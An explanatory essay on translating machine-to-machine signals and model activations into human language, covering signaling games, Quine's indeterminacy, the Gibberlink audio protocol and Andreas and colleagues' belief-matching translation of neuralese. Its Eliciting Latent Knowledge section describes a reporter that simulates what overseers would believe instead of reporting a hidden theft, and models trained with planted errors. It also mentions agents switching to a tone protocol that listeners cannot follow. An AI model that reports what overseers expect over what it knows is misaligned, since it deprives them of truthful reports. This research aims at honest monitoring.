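# Translating machine-to-machine languages into human language: methods, limits and the problem of shared grounding

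## What it means to translate a machine's message

Machine-to-machine languages are systems of signals that artificial agents use to pass information to one another. Engineers design some of these languages and decide in advance what each signal means. Others form during training, when researchers reward two or more neural networks for succeeding at a joint task and let them exchange signals. The networks come to use these signals in regular ways that nobody has written down. Translating a signal from either kind of language means producing text in a human language that has the same meaning.

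In some experiments, the agents exchange discrete symbols from a fixed list, so a researcher can at least count them and see when one recurs. In others, the agents exchange vectors, or lists of numbers, which may never repeat exactly. Vectors suit training because a computer can calculate how a small change in each number would have changed the result, then adjust the sending network accordingly. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) named such vector codes neuralese in *Translating Neuralese*.

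Researchers also try to translate vectors that never leave a single model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a large language model cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector, and computes further vectors from these until it can estimate how probable each possible next token is. An activation is the vector that a neural network computes at one layer and one position in its input. "Message" is a loose word for an activation, because later layers of the same model use it but ordinary training does not reward the model for making it intelligible to a partner. An embedding is a vector that a model produces to represent a whole text, image or word, and programs compare embeddings to find similar texts or pictures.

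### An encoding with a key

In early 2025, a video circulated widely of two voice assistants that Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built at a London hackathon held by the speech company ElevenLabs. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the developers had instructed one assistant to get a hotel room for a wedding and the other to handle the booking. The two began in spoken English. Once the caller said it was an AI agent, the booking assistant proposed switching modes, and they continued in a warble like a dial-up modem's. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, call it a protocol that no human listener could follow, which is true of the unaided ear.

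The assistants had not invented a language, though. Starkov explained, in answers reproduced in the forum post *Gibberlink*, that the agents had instructions to switch to the protocol if they believed the other side was also an AI agent that supported it. The tones came from ggwave, a free software library for sending data by sound, whose documentation describes the whole scheme. The program cuts the data into chunks of four bits, and a published table assigns a frequency to every possible chunk. Six tones sound at once, out of 96 frequencies spaced 46.875 hertz apart, so each chord carries three bytes, or about three letters of English. The receiving program measures the frequencies, looks them up in the same table to recover the data, and uses extra bytes to correct errors.

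Anyone can read the hotel conversation as text by playing the video to the library's public web page. The tones carried words, which the same language models kept composing after the switch, although ElevenLabs described structured data replacing words. At 8 to 16 bytes per second, the tones transmit English at roughly the speed of ordinary speech.

Anyone with a table that matches a code's signals to text can turn every signal back into the text it came from and check the result. A code that networks develop in training has no such table, and the networks' designers can read it no more easily than anyone else.

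### How a code without a key arises

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest setting for this in his book *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of several states the world is in and transmits one signal from a fixed set. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both players win if the act fits the state. Suppose there are two states, dry weather and rain; two signals, A and B; and two acts, opening a greenhouse roof and closing it. Two codes work perfectly: A for dry and B for rain, or the other way round. Neither is better, since nothing about the letter A makes it more suitable for one kind of weather than the other.

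According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most philosophers take a convention to be a free choice among equally good alternatives. Lewis also wanted to explain how a convention could arise without any agreement, since people without a language cannot discuss which one to adopt.

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) showed that players can learn to signal by following a simple rule. The sender keeps one urn for each state and the receiver one for each signal. Every urn starts with two balls, one for each option, and the players choose by drawing a ball at random. Each player then puts the ball back and, if they won, adds another of the same colour.

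At first the players win half the time. Suppose their first win comes in the rain, when the sender draws A and the receiver closes the roof. The next time it rains, the sender will draw A with probability 2/3, and the receiver will respond to A by closing the roof with probability 2/3. Including the chance that they succeed with B, their probability of winning is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or 61%. In dry weather, their chance drops to 5/12, or 42%, because the receiver now tends to close the roof in response to A there too. This chance recovers as wins with B accumulate in the sender's dry-weather urn. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of wins tends to 100%, and that each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2.

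By then each signal carries one bit of information. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *s* is

log₂ [ P(*s* | *m*) / P(*s*) ],

the logarithm of how much more probable the state becomes once the signal has arrived. Before any learning, the probability of rain is 1/2 with or without the signal A, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. In a finished code where A goes with rain, the probability rises from 1/2 to 1, and the logarithm of 2 is one. Yet a bystander who has only a log of the As and Bs cannot tell which code the players use, however long the log is, because rain and dry weather are equally frequent and both codes would leave the same statistics. The bystander has to see the weather, or at least the roof. The thing or situation that a message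 is about is its referent, and the letters alone do not reveal it.

Neural networks have adjustable connections instead of the urns used by the players in this model, but reward similarly favours any code that works. Most experiments on trained agents use the referential game, which derives from Lewis's game. A speaker sees a target and sends a message about it. The listener must then either pick the target from a set of candidates or rebuild it from the message (Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*).

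Larger codes often match signals to states less neatly than the greenhouse code does. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied the same kind of learning with any number of states and signals, and proved that it can settle permanently on a flawed code. If the greenhouse also had snow, a third signal C and a third act, heating the roof, the pair might end up using A and B interchangeably for dry weather and C for both rain and snow. If the three kinds of weather were equally common, they would win every time it was dry and half the time otherwise, or two thirds of the time overall. A translator would find no difference in meaning between A and B, and neither "rain" nor "snow" would be a correct translation of C.

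Freeborn discusses an error that is harder to notice, in which a word-by-word translation correctly describes what the senders do but not what the receiver has learned. In the example, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender's signal depends on the garment and another's on the colour, so an onlooker would naturally translate them as "dress" and "red". However, the receiver in the usual model learns a response to each pair of signals as a whole, so if one signal is missing, it can do nothing with the other.

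### Parallel data and grounding

A system can translate between French and English without any information about what the words refer to. It learns from parallel data, which are pairs of French and English messages known to have the same meaning, and can translate a French sentence by choosing the English sentence most likely to be paired with it. Andreas and colleagues point out that no such data exist for a learned code, because it has no bilingual speakers.

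Agents and people may send messages that serve different purposes in the same situation, so recording and pairing those messages would not be enough for translation either. An agent in the greenhouse might report the humidity at a moment when a person would mention the rain.

A translator without parallel data can instead rely on what the messages are about. Grounding is the link between signals and what they are about, and discussions of it usually start with a thought experiment by the psychologist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese characters and never to what any of them means. Harnad considered this difficult but possible, since codebreakers and scholars of ancient scripts do something similar. They succeed because they already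 have a first language and experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary.

Harnad argued against the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by their shapes alone. He argued that such symbols get their meaning from the people who interpret them, and proposed tying the most basic symbols to categories that a system learns through its senses. Not every word needs to be tied to the senses in this way. According to *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), the regress of defining words by other words stops once enough of the defining words have their meaning from some other source, and definitions can supply the rest.

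A translator needs to find out what a machine's signals are about, but does not need to know whether they mean anything to the machine itself. Like Harnad's codebreaker, the translator already has a language and experience of a world to draw on. But a scholar who deciphers an ancient script also shares much of the scribes' world, including weather, animals and debts. A translator shares far less with a network trained on the greenhouse game, which has encountered only two kinds of weather and a roof.

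With language models it is less clear what the reader and the machine have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem returns for systems that compute over vectors. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and consider the central one to be the connection between an internal representation and the thing it stands for. In their view, some language models have this connection, particularly those trained further on human feedback, and a model can get it without a camera or a body.

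Xie and Alanwar are more cautious. They compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, while the receiver holds the content, which comes from the senses. If they are right, a reader who decodes the word "rain" from a model's activation supplies the feeling of wetness from personal experience.

### Four senses of "same meaning"

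A shared world gives the translator something to check a translation against, but what a correct translation has to preserve is still an open question. Suppose the sender in the greenhouse example now has a separate signal for each of the three kinds of weather and uses A for rain.

The most familiar requirement is that a message and its translation refer to the same things. "Rain" translates the signal A if the sender transmits A when it rains and at no other time. To establish this, a translator needs a record of what the sender observed each time it sent a signal.

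One can instead require the translation to produce the same belief in a listener as the original message, where a belief is an assignment of probabilities to the states the sender might have seen. That belief also depends on what the listener already knows. Someone holding a thermometer that reads 20 degrees would form the same belief on hearing "rain" or "something is falling from the sky", although the second phrase also covers snow. To apply this criterion, the translator must know how likely agents and people are to use each message in each situation, and what the listener can see without being told.

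An engineer who wants people and machines to work together may only need a translation that causes the same action as the original message. If the roof has to close for both rain and snow, "snow" is a correct translation of A by this standard, even though it gives the human reader a false idea of the weather. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs instead because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. A translator who matches actions must be able to observe or predict what listeners do after each message.

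The remaining possibility is that a translation should contain enough information to rebuild the original. This is stricter in one respect, since "rain" fails if the original also recorded that 14 millimetres fell. It suits activations, which have no listener whose beliefs or actions could be used to test the translation. In a natural language autoencoder, the system that Denamganaï examines, one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the new vector points in nearly the same direction as the old one. This method requires activations and a second model to rebuild them, but no record of the weather and no human reader.

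That makes rebuilding the easiest of the four standards to apply on a large scale, but it also means that two models that learn together could in principle pass the test with wording that means something else to a person, or nothing at all. Denamganaï adds that the training compares each text with a single target and never requires the text to rule out a false account. The other standards bring in the outside world, but they do not guarantee a unique answer either. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translations can fit everything a translator could ever observe.

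## Two thought experiments on translations that fit the evidence and are still wrong

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. The linguist has no interpreter, and the language has no known relatives. The linguist's only data are what reaches the speakers' senses and what they say and do in response. Quine called this task radical translation. Someone with a log of a trained network's signals and a record of its inputs is in much the same position.

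### The linguist and the rabbit

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist notes "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. The linguist cannot test it just by listening for more examples. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so a record of spontaneous remarks would never show that the other two also fit. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether speakers agree. The linguist also has to guess which reply means "yes". If the replies are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat speakers' own remarks back to them, and the more common reply is probably "yes".

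Eventually the linguist has good evidence that speakers agree to "Gavagai?" under the same conditions as English speakers would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine defined a sentence's stimulus meaning as the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree to it, together with those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. He chose stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. The two sentences' stimulus meanings may not match exactly. If speakers know of a fly that lives around rabbits, seeing it could persuade them that a blur in the grass is a rabbit, while the linguist remains unsure. But more observation can show whether the linguist has translated the sentence roughly correctly.

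The *word* "gavagai" is harder to translate. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear or a foot still on the animal), or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some of its parts and one of its stages. Speakers would therefore agree to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever of the three the word applied to.

Pointing alone cannot show which translation is right, because a finger that points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at its current stage. The linguist also has to ask a question, such as pointing at a rabbit twice, a minute apart, and asking whether this is the same gavagai. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means rabbit and no if it means rabbit stage. But the question has to be in the speakers' language, so the linguist must first decide which of their expressions means "is the same as".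 Yes is the correct answer if the expression used means "is the same as" and gavagais are rabbits, but also if it means "is a stage of the same animal as" and gavagais are rabbit stages.

Quine called guesses of this kind analytical hypotheses. Translators need them because a finite dictionary and grammar must translate infinitely many sentences, and observation directly tests only a few. A translator who changes the translation of "gavagai" can compensate by changing the translations of "same", the plural and so on, until the translation of every testable sentence fits the evidence as well as before. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything speakers say, or would say under any stimulation, and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. The manuals can differ much more on a sentence like "Neutrinos lack mass" than on one like "Gavagai".

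He did not produce two such manuals. He wrote that doing so would take a second complete translation of some language, and he thought that reflection on the linguist's data and methods was convincing enough. His step from one word to a whole language therefore rests on plausibility, and a reader may accept the rabbit example without accepting that step.

### No evidence, or no fact

A linguist who has seen only brown rabbits does not know whether "gavagai" covers white ones, but may find out when a white one appears. Quine thought the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages was different, because all possible evidence would fit both equally well. He concluded that there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about", and called this the indeterminacy of translation.

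Quine's conclusion depends on his view that the meaning of words consists only in people's dispositions to respond to what they can observe. Someone who believes that meaning depends partly on what happens inside the speaker can accept that the manuals fit the evidence equally well and still hold that one is correct. Quine considered whether a bilingual person's nervous system might contain the correct pairing of sentences. He granted that it might contain a pairing, but replied that another bilingual could have a conflicting one and speak both languages in exactly the same way.

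### What the replies assume about the speaker

The philosopher Donald Davidson took up Quine's problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe a circle in which an interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to find out what the speaker's words mean, and vice versa. If a speaker says "Gavagai" as a cat runs through tall grass, either the word covers cats or the speaker has mistaken the cat for a rabbit.

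Davidson broke the circle by assuming that most of what the speaker believes is true. The interpreter then looks for the translation that makes most of the sentences the speaker accepts true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this principle of charity into coherence (whether the speaker's beliefs are consistent with one another) and correspondence (whether they fit the world). Quine had a milder version, which was that beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. Davidson thought charity was a condition of interpreting anyone at all.

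Charity rules out many translation manuals. One that translates "gavagai" as "cat" would make speakers wrong nearly every time they used the word. But charity does not rule out "undetached rabbit part", because a speaker who reports one whenever a rabbit appears is also right every time. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises Quine's claim that switching between rabbits, their parts and their temporal slices has no significant effect on which sentences count as true. Davidson accepted that no fact settles what individual words refer to. His reply helps with what speakers mean by whole sentences, but it does not solve the original puzzle about the word.

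It also assumes that the interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence to be true. Stokhof observes in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* that people catch a constant liar because the liar's words eventually clash with the liar's actions. A liar who could separate the two completely, and who otherwise behaved like everyone else, would escape detection.

A naturalist reply appeals to what the speaker and the linguist share as animals. Philopedia's *Gavagai Problem* gives the usual considerations: human perception picks out whole objects, people want to communicate efficiently, and evolution has given them similar reasons to notice predators and prey. A short, common word is therefore much more likely to mean "rabbit" than "undetached rabbit part". Quine anticipated this reply, writing that the linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short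 word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. He accepted this as a working rule, but not as a law about how people speak.

The linguist can reasonably assume that human strangers divide up a scene as the linguist does, because they have similar eyes and may also see the rabbit as food. An engineer who translates a signal from a photo-sorting neural network as "rabbit" makes the same assumption about the network, but it might be responding to patches of fur.

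The engineer can inspect a machine's internal states, an advantage that Quine's linguist lacks. Quine thought it would be inappropriate to look into a speaker's head even if it were possible, because he wanted to study language as a social practice. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a successor to Quine's and Davidson's projects in which an interpreter works out a machine's beliefs and desires from its algorithm, its internal states and its surroundings. One might hope that these internal states would settle what behaviour leaves open.

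### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which a machine contains the information a person wants, but training may still fail to bring it out. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with so many sensors and mechanisms that people cannot operate it well, so they have an AI system operate it. One part of this system, the predictor, takes a camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to people.

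Actions that leave a convincing fake on the pedestal would look as good on video as actions that keep the real diamond there. Yet to predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap in some way. It therefore contains the information that the diamond is gone, although the video does not show it. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a model to report such information eliciting latent knowledge.

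They consider adding a reporter, a component that translates the predictor's activations into English answers to questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on situations they understand well enough to answer the questions themselves. For instance, they could let a weak AI run the vault, since its attempts to tamper with the camera would be obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when they can no longer tell what has happened.

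The authors compare possible reporters by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on others. The people's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, with whatever occupies that point as its value.

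One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks through the predictor's points for the diamond and answers with whichever of the people's options covers its location. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. The table compares their answers to the question of whether the diamond is in the vault.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | People's own answer |
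|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily hangs a picture over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief places a perfect picture over the lens and takes the diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only for the perfect picture, and people would get that case wrong. If they leave it out of the training data, both reporters get a perfect score. If they include it with their own answer, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistake. Training adjusts a reporter according to its score, so neither choice of data favors the direct translator. The paper claims only that training could produce the human simulator, not that it would.

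Better data would expose some wrong reporters but not all of them. If someone planned a subtle theft, carried it out, and supplied the correct answer from inside knowledge, a reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would fail. A reporter that simulated an ideally thorough person, who checks for every trick a human could devise, would pass, but it would still be wrong about an attack that exploited physics unknown to people.

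### Feedback and internal structure

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They count an answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* as honest if no other value ŷ is more probable according to the agent's own model, given what it observes:

P_agent(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P_agent(*Y* = ŷ | observations).

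An honest answer can be false if the agent's model is poor. The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern the agent can learn, then every agent that performs optimally in all situations simulates the evaluator.

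The theorem for a perfect evaluator does not give a probability that training will go wrong. It also does not rule out methods that favour one reporter on grounds other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues had looked for such methods, including one that penalises a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last. Suppose the thief's picture eventually tears, so that anyone who watched to the end would discover the theft. The human simulator needs the end of the predicted video to work out what a person would believe, while the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The method also penalises the reporter's own computation, because a reporter could otherwise avoid the first penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating all the work itself.

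The authors gave a counterexample to this proposal in which a more careful thief first alters the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the alteration. Once the predictor has worked out what happens to the camera, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has worked out whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering yes as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will think so, while an honest reporter has to continue until it finds whether the diamond will stay. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favors the dishonest reporter. The authors reject a method if they can construct any plausible case in which it fails, so this counterexample does not show that the penalty would fail in most real systems.

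Some evidence suggests that a model's internal states can reveal information missing from its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations, especially from middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answers. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the correct answers, while the owners of the vault do not know them.

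### When the model has no word for "diamond"

Friedl and colleagues assumed that the agent and the people divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues did not, and much of their report concerns ontology mismatch, where the concepts a model uses to make predictions differ from human ones. A predictor might track atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social trends from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people would not recognise the model's internal variables as concepts at all.

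A mismatch between human concepts and the predictor's makes the direct translator harder to find. It has to define "diamond" in terms of the predictor's concepts, and that definition may be very long. The human simulator only has to reproduce human reasoning, which does not become more complicated when the predictor does. A training method that preferred simple reporters could therefore favour the simulator.

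The LessWrong forum post *core assumptions of elk* argues that the thought experiment depends on a concept of a diamond that is natural for both the people and the predictor. Without one, according to the post, the two reporters might not differ in any natural way, and the problem would be unsolvable. Friedl and colleagues also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model.

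At that point the vault case begins to resemble Quine's. There may be no fact about what the predictor "believes" about the diamond, just as Quine held that there is no fact about whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to rabbit stages. But the diamond is still either there or gone, so the answer "yes" is true or false whatever the predictor's concepts are.

In both stories, people test a translation on cases they can observe, and its rivals pass every test too. The linguist could see a thousand more rabbits, or the vault's owners a thousand more clumsy thefts, without ruling out the rivals, because the rivals agree about all of these cases. Charity, similar senses and penalties on computation can help choose between translations that pass the same tests, but each brings in an assumption about the speaker or the machine. The owners can also open the vault to check whether the diamond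 is there, at least while they still know how to tell a diamond from a fake. The linguist can't settle the question by looking, because anyone who looks at a rabbit will also find its parts and its current stage.

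## Two simulated cars: translating messages by the beliefs they cause

A translator has an easier job than Quine's linguist if someone has built the speaker's world and can list every situation the speaker might be in. Andreas and colleagues worked with simulated worlds like this, and the most demanding was a driving game. Two cars start at random places on an eight-by-eight grid with one of five road layouts. Each driver has to reach their own goal without hitting the other car, which they cannot see. On each turn, a driver can go forward, go back, turn left, turn right or wait, and can also send a message.

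When neural networks drive the cars, each message is a vector of 64 numbers. Each network receives its car's position, direction and goal, the identity of the map, and the other network's last message. It also keeps a memory from turn to turn. The researchers added random noise to every number in transit so that the code could not depend on differences in the fourth decimal place.

They also needed to know what people say in the same position. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 25 cents each to play in pairs. The instructions described a drive through thick fog with another car somewhere on the road. Players could send messages of one to three words and had to send at least one per game. The researchers collected 382 games and more than 2,000 messages, and set aside 100 games for testing.

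These transcripts are not parallel data, but one could treat them as if they were by finding which vectors the networks send in the situations where people spoke, then translating each vector as the phrase that most often goes with it. A conventional translation system would work in roughly this way. In slides for a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues show how it goes wrong. Someone looks at a difficult formula and says "not sure". Of the others who look at it, one says "dunno", but more say "yes". A translator that goes by frequency will therefore translate "not sure" as "yes".

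### The hexagon and the lever

The alternative is to look for a phrase that has the same effect on a listener as the message. Andreas and colleagues used a small example to show that producing the same belief and producing the same action can require different translations.

There are three shapes: a large square, a large hexagon and a small circle. One language has a word for each. The other has only two words, "few" for shapes with few sides (the square) and "many" for the hexagon and the circle. A speaker learns which shape is the target and sends one word. The listener then pulls a lever marked "large" or one marked "small", and both players win if the lever matches the target's size. Speakers of the first language can win every time, while speakers of the second can win at most two times in three.

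Suppose a translator must translate "hexagon" into the second language. "Many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, since it leaves only the hexagon and the circle as possibilities. But one is large and the other small, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. "Few" makes the listener think of the square, which is the wrong shape but the right size, and so guarantees a win. A translator who cares only about the action must therefore choose "few", even though it misleads the listener about the shape.

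Translating by belief is meant to let people also understand the agents and diagnose their faults. A driver who gets "few" as the translation of "hexagon" will do well until the task changes. If the next game depends on the number of sides, what that driver has learned about the code will be wrong.

### Scoring a translation

Write *x* for the speaker's situation, *c* for the context (what the listener can see) and *z* for the message. Bayes' rule gives the belief that the message causes in that context:

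β(*z*, *c*) = P(*x* | *z*, *c*) = P(*z* | *x*) P(*x*, *c*) / Σ P(*z* | *x*′) P(*x*′, *c*),

where the sum runs over all the situations *x*′ the speaker could be in. Neither people nor networks need to carry out this calculation. It describes what a listener could reasonably conclude who knew how the speaker uses messages.

Belief matching counts "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", Quine's rival translations of "gavagai", as the same translation, because they leave a listener with the same probabilities for what the speaker saw.

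To compare a message *z* with a candidate translation *z*′, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two beliefs:

KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(*x*) ln [ β(*x*) / β′(*x*) ].

This is zero when the beliefs are identical. It grows as they move apart, and becomes infinite if the translation rules out a situation that the original message allows. The translation score *q* is the expected divergence over contexts:

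*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[ KL( β(*z*, *c*) ‖ β(*z*′, *c*) ) | *z*, *z*′ ].

The expectation weights each combination of situation and context in proportion to P(*x*, *c*) × P(*z* | *x*) × P(*z*′ | *x*), so contexts where both messages are likely get more weight. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*.

In a toy example, the speaker's car is north of an intersection, in it or south of it, and the listener considers the three positions equally likely. The first row of the table gives the probability that an agent sends a certain vector from each position. Human speakers say "ok" half the time in every position, and occasionally say "at crossing".

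| Message | Sent when north | Sent when in intersection | Sent when south | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's vector | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| "ok" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| "at crossing" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 12.5%, 75%, 12.5% |

For "at crossing", the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.10/0.125) = 0.007. For "ok", it is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.333) + 0.2 × ln(0.10/0.333) = 0.46. Belief matching therefore chooses "at crossing". The conventional criterion chooses "ok" because when the agent sends this vector, a person in its place would say "ok" with probability 0.5 and "at crossing" with probability 0.1.

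If the listener could see that the road to the south was empty, only two places would remain, and the divergences would be 0.004 and 0.34. The full score averages over such contexts.

In the real games there are far too many situations and contexts to sum over, so the procedure samples them:

1. Draw a few combinations of a speaker's situation and a listener's context from the game.
2. For each one, draw some distractors, which are other situations the speaker could be in given what the listener sees.
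3. Compute the divergence over the true situation and its distractors alone.
4. Average the results, using the weights described above.
5. Repeat for every phrase on the list and keep the phrase with the lowest score.

The translation method still has to estimate how likely the agent is to send a given vector in a given situation, and how likely people are to use a given phrase there. The agent's messages also depend on its memory of earlier turns, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the messages from the current situation alone. They trained a network of the same design on the human transcripts to predict phrases.

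### Two guarantees, with conditions

The hexagon example raises the worry that a translator who preserves beliefs may cost the players a lot of reward. The paper's first proposition puts a limit on the cost in a simplified game, where a speaker sends one message, a listener takes one action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. The listener has to be rational, in the sense of choosing the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If *q* is at most *D* for the translations used, then

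expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward without translation − √(2*D*).

In the toy case, *D* is 0.007 for "at crossing", so √(2*D*) is about 0.12. If two agents earned 0.90 on average with their own code, an agent and a person using the translator would earn at least 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 on average.

The proof first converts divergence into a distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds δ by √(KL/2), and Jensen's inequality extends this to averages over contexts, so the average δ is at most √(*D*/2). In the toy case this bound is 0.059, and the true δ is 0.05. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ. The action that the original message would have led to therefore has an expected reward at most δ lower under the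 translated belief than under the original. The listener chooses an action that is at least as good under the translated belief, and switching back to the original belief lowers that action's expected reward by at most another δ. The listener therefore loses at most 2δ in expected reward, and the average loss over contexts is at most 2√(*D*/2) = √(2*D*).

The bound is useful only when some phrase closely matches the message. For "ok" it allows a loss of 0.96, nearly the whole reward. It guarantees nothing in the hexagon example, where the divergence from "hexagon" to "many" is ln 2, or 0.69, and the allowed loss is 1.18, more than the whole reward.

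The proposition also leaves a condition unstated. Its proof averages δ over contexts in which both messages are likely, then treats the result as if it covered every context in which the agent sends its message. Suppose the agent sends the same vector from the intersection on two equally common maps. On the first map, a tree stands at the intersection, and people say "by the tree" exactly when they are there. On the second, the tree is at the other end of the road, so people say "by the tree" at that end and almost never at the intersection. The second map therefore has almost no weight in *q*, and "by the tree" gets a nearly perfect score, but a listener who relied on it would be wrong about the car's position half the time. The guarantee holds if agents and people use the two messages in a similar mix of contexts, which a translator would have to check separately.

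The second proposition covers cases where people describe the same thing in different ways. Some players in a colour game might distinguish two colours by lightness and others by hue, and drivers might give their position on the map or relative to a landmark. If each group uses its own phrases, and only one group's phrases match the agent's messages perfectly, belief matching translates every message into a phrase from that group, however small the group is.

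This follows from Bayes' rule. If people said "at crossing" a hundred times less often in all three places, the ratios between those frequencies would stay the same, and so would the belief and the score. The conventional criterion, however, would rate the phrase a hundred times lower.

In practice, a phrase has to be common enough for someone to estimate those ratios. The researchers kept only driving messages that people had sent more than three times, colour words that appeared at least five times, and the 50 most frequent two-word phrases from descriptions of birds. This probably excluded any strategy that only one driver used.

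### Colours, birds and cars

The colour and bird experiments were referential games with two candidates. The colour names came from a survey by the web comic xkcd, and the birds from a standard collection of photographs with written descriptions.

To test a translation, the researchers gave a listener the translated message and two possible situations, and the listener guessed which one the speaker had been in. Random guessing scores 0.50. The simulation records every situation, so the researchers could check every guess, unlike in the diamond vault. Testing thousands of translations on people would have been slow, so the English-speaking listener was a "model human", a simple statistical model trained on human data to judge how well a message's words fit a situation. It agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

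| Speaker and listener | Translation | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | None | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to model human | None | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to model human | Random phrase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent to model human | Conventional | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to model human | Belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Person to agent | Random vector | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
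| Person to agent | Conventional | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person to agent | Belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching beat the conventional criterion in every game and in both directions. On colours, the model human did slightly better with translated vectors than with messages from people (0.86 against 0.83). Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agent had found a better strategy than the people in the data and that translation preserved it. Another possible reason is that people sometimes pick a poor word, while the translator always picks the highest-scoring one, using statistics from the same kind of human data that trained the listener.

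The translations look sensible. The best words for one colour message were "magenta", "hot" and "rose" ("hot" presumably from "hot pink"), and for another "olive", "puke" and "pea". The translator rendered one bird message as "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and another as "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". The authors concluded that the agent told birds apart by coarse features such as size and colour. But the translator could choose only from 50 common phrases about birds, and it always returned the closest one. If the agent had been reporting the colour of the sky behind the bird, the output would still have been about birds. The scores are better evidence than the phrases that the translations are connected to the messages, because unconnected phrases would not have raised the listener's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75.

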